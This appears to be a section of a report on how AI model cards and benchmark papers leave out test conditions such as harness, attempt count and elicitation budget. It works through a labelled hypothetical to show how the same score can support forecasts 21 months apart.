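In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from that spring: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write the standard. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time, so the typical report was probably worse. For most tests, two of the researchers graded independently before all three settled on a result, and they invited the companies to object.

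Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least in part by at least one test in the reports, but no single test came close to meeting that many. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it. Anthropic's best met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

Each company disclosed something useful that another left out. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts. OpenAI also explained clearly how it made a test of laboratory protocols harder by replacing multiple-choice questions with open ones.

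None of the reports met even the minimum standard for the other seven criteria. Among other things, they lacked sample questions, the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion, and a detailed account of elicitation. The elicitation details matter most for correcting a score, but the reports contained only basic information, too little to judge whether a score was close to the model's full ability or far below it.

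A test's format can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test when they had to pick one correct answer. The test's creators later asked both models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A forecaster who used OpenAI's figures would have seen no improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but the forecaster would also have needed to know that this easier format might no longer distinguish between strong models, and the test's creators had not yet published the format they recommended.

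Developers may leave out elicitation details because they could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest giving the details to an independent reviewer who can state publicly that the testers followed good practice. Such a statement would justify assuming a smaller elicitation gap, but the forecaster would still need to know the harness and budget to compare the score with others.

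The comparison covers three reports, one area of risk and a few months. Its authors think that reporting has become more detailed over time, and later system cards partly support this. For example, OpenAI published its indicative thresholds and two ways of counting refusals in its card for Astra. Broader evidence suggests the opposite. Gringras and Salahshoor cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40.

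### Public benchmark scores

Large collections of benchmark scores also omit details of how the tests were run. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result, such as the prompt format or the reasoning setting. In a comparison of developers' reports with outside reports, the outside reports supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers' supplied none. Some settings may be missing only because nobody copied them into the database.

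In the audit, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one organisation, so a forecaster can rarely check one source against another. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave the paper that introduced SWE-bench half marks for disclosing its test settings. The SWE-bench paper stated that each model made one attempt per problem and always chose the likeliest next word, but it gave no random seed or test date. The missing date matters more than the missing seed, because a company can change the model behind a name such as GPT-4, while the seed hardly matters when a model always chooses the likeliest word.

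### The conditions a forecaster needs

A forecaster can use a score with reasonable confidence if the publication states the following conditions.

| Test condition | Possible error if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test date | The score goes on the trend under the wrong model or date |
| Reasoning setting and active safeguards | A disabled feature or a refusal looks like a lack of ability |
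| Harness and tools | An improvement in software looks like an improvement in the model |
| Budget of tokens, time or money per task | A test that stopped early looks like a failure |
| Number of attempts and how testers combined them | The best of ten attempts passes for a typical one |
| Benchmark version, answer format and scoring rules | Scores from different tests look comparable |
| Number of runs and the spread of results | A chance difference looks like progress |

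Existing checklists cover most of this, but few of their items are mandatory. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist and want journals to reject a paper without review if it omits the model version, the reasoning mode or the kind of capability it claims to measure. A separate specification for the same checklist would instead require the model version and the test date. A paper could satisfy either rule without describing its harness, budget or number of attempts.

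An invented example shows how missing test details can harm a forecast. Suppose a report gives a model's score on a set of hacking tasks as 40%, with no further details. A forecaster wants to know when models with good tools will complete 80% of the tasks in a single attempt. She believes scores under those conditions rise by two log-odds units a year.

In one reading, the model made one attempt per task in a simple harness with a small budget, so its score is a lower bound. If earlier comparisons suggest that better conditions add one log-odds unit, which is within the range measured on SWE-bench Verified, the forecaster should correct the score upward to 64%. She would then expect it to reach 80% in about five months.

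In the other reading, the model had the best available harness and ten attempts per task, and the testers counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. If all tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the single-attempt rate *p* satisfies

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.40,

so *p* is about 5%. The wait is then about 26 months.

| | Simple harness, one attempt | Best harness, ten attempts |
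|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 40% | 40% |
| Comparable score | 64% | 5% |
| Wait until 80% | 5 months | 26 months |

The same published score leads to forecasts 21 months apart under the two readings. A forecaster who doesn't know the test conditions can't tell whether to correct the score up or down. The midpoint between the two dates would be wrong under both readings, so she should enter the whole range or leave the score out.

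Even knowing the number of attempts is not quite enough to work out the single-attempt rate. If the model always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts make no difference, so the single-attempt rate is also 40% and the wait is 11 months. Testers could remove this uncertainty by also publishing the average success rate per attempt.

### The size of the error

None of these audits measured how wrong any forecast was. If a paper doesn't describe its test harness, readers can't correct the score, but an auditor can't tell from the omission how large the correction should be. The testers may have elicited the model very well without describing how. The disagreements that Reuel and colleagues found between organisations come closest to measuring an error, but they concern scores, not the forecasts people made from them.

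The audits also don't show how many forecasters relied on the publications. A weak medical paper would hardly affect the best-known forecasts of AI progress, which use other inputs. It could matter more to a hospital or regulator that wants to know when AI will be good enough for a particular task.

Researchers could measure the error by rerunning the tests from a random sample of the audited papers on the same models with better elicitation. They would then apply the same forecasting method to the old and new scores and compare the predicted dates. Developers replace models quickly, so researchers would have to start while the original versions were still available.
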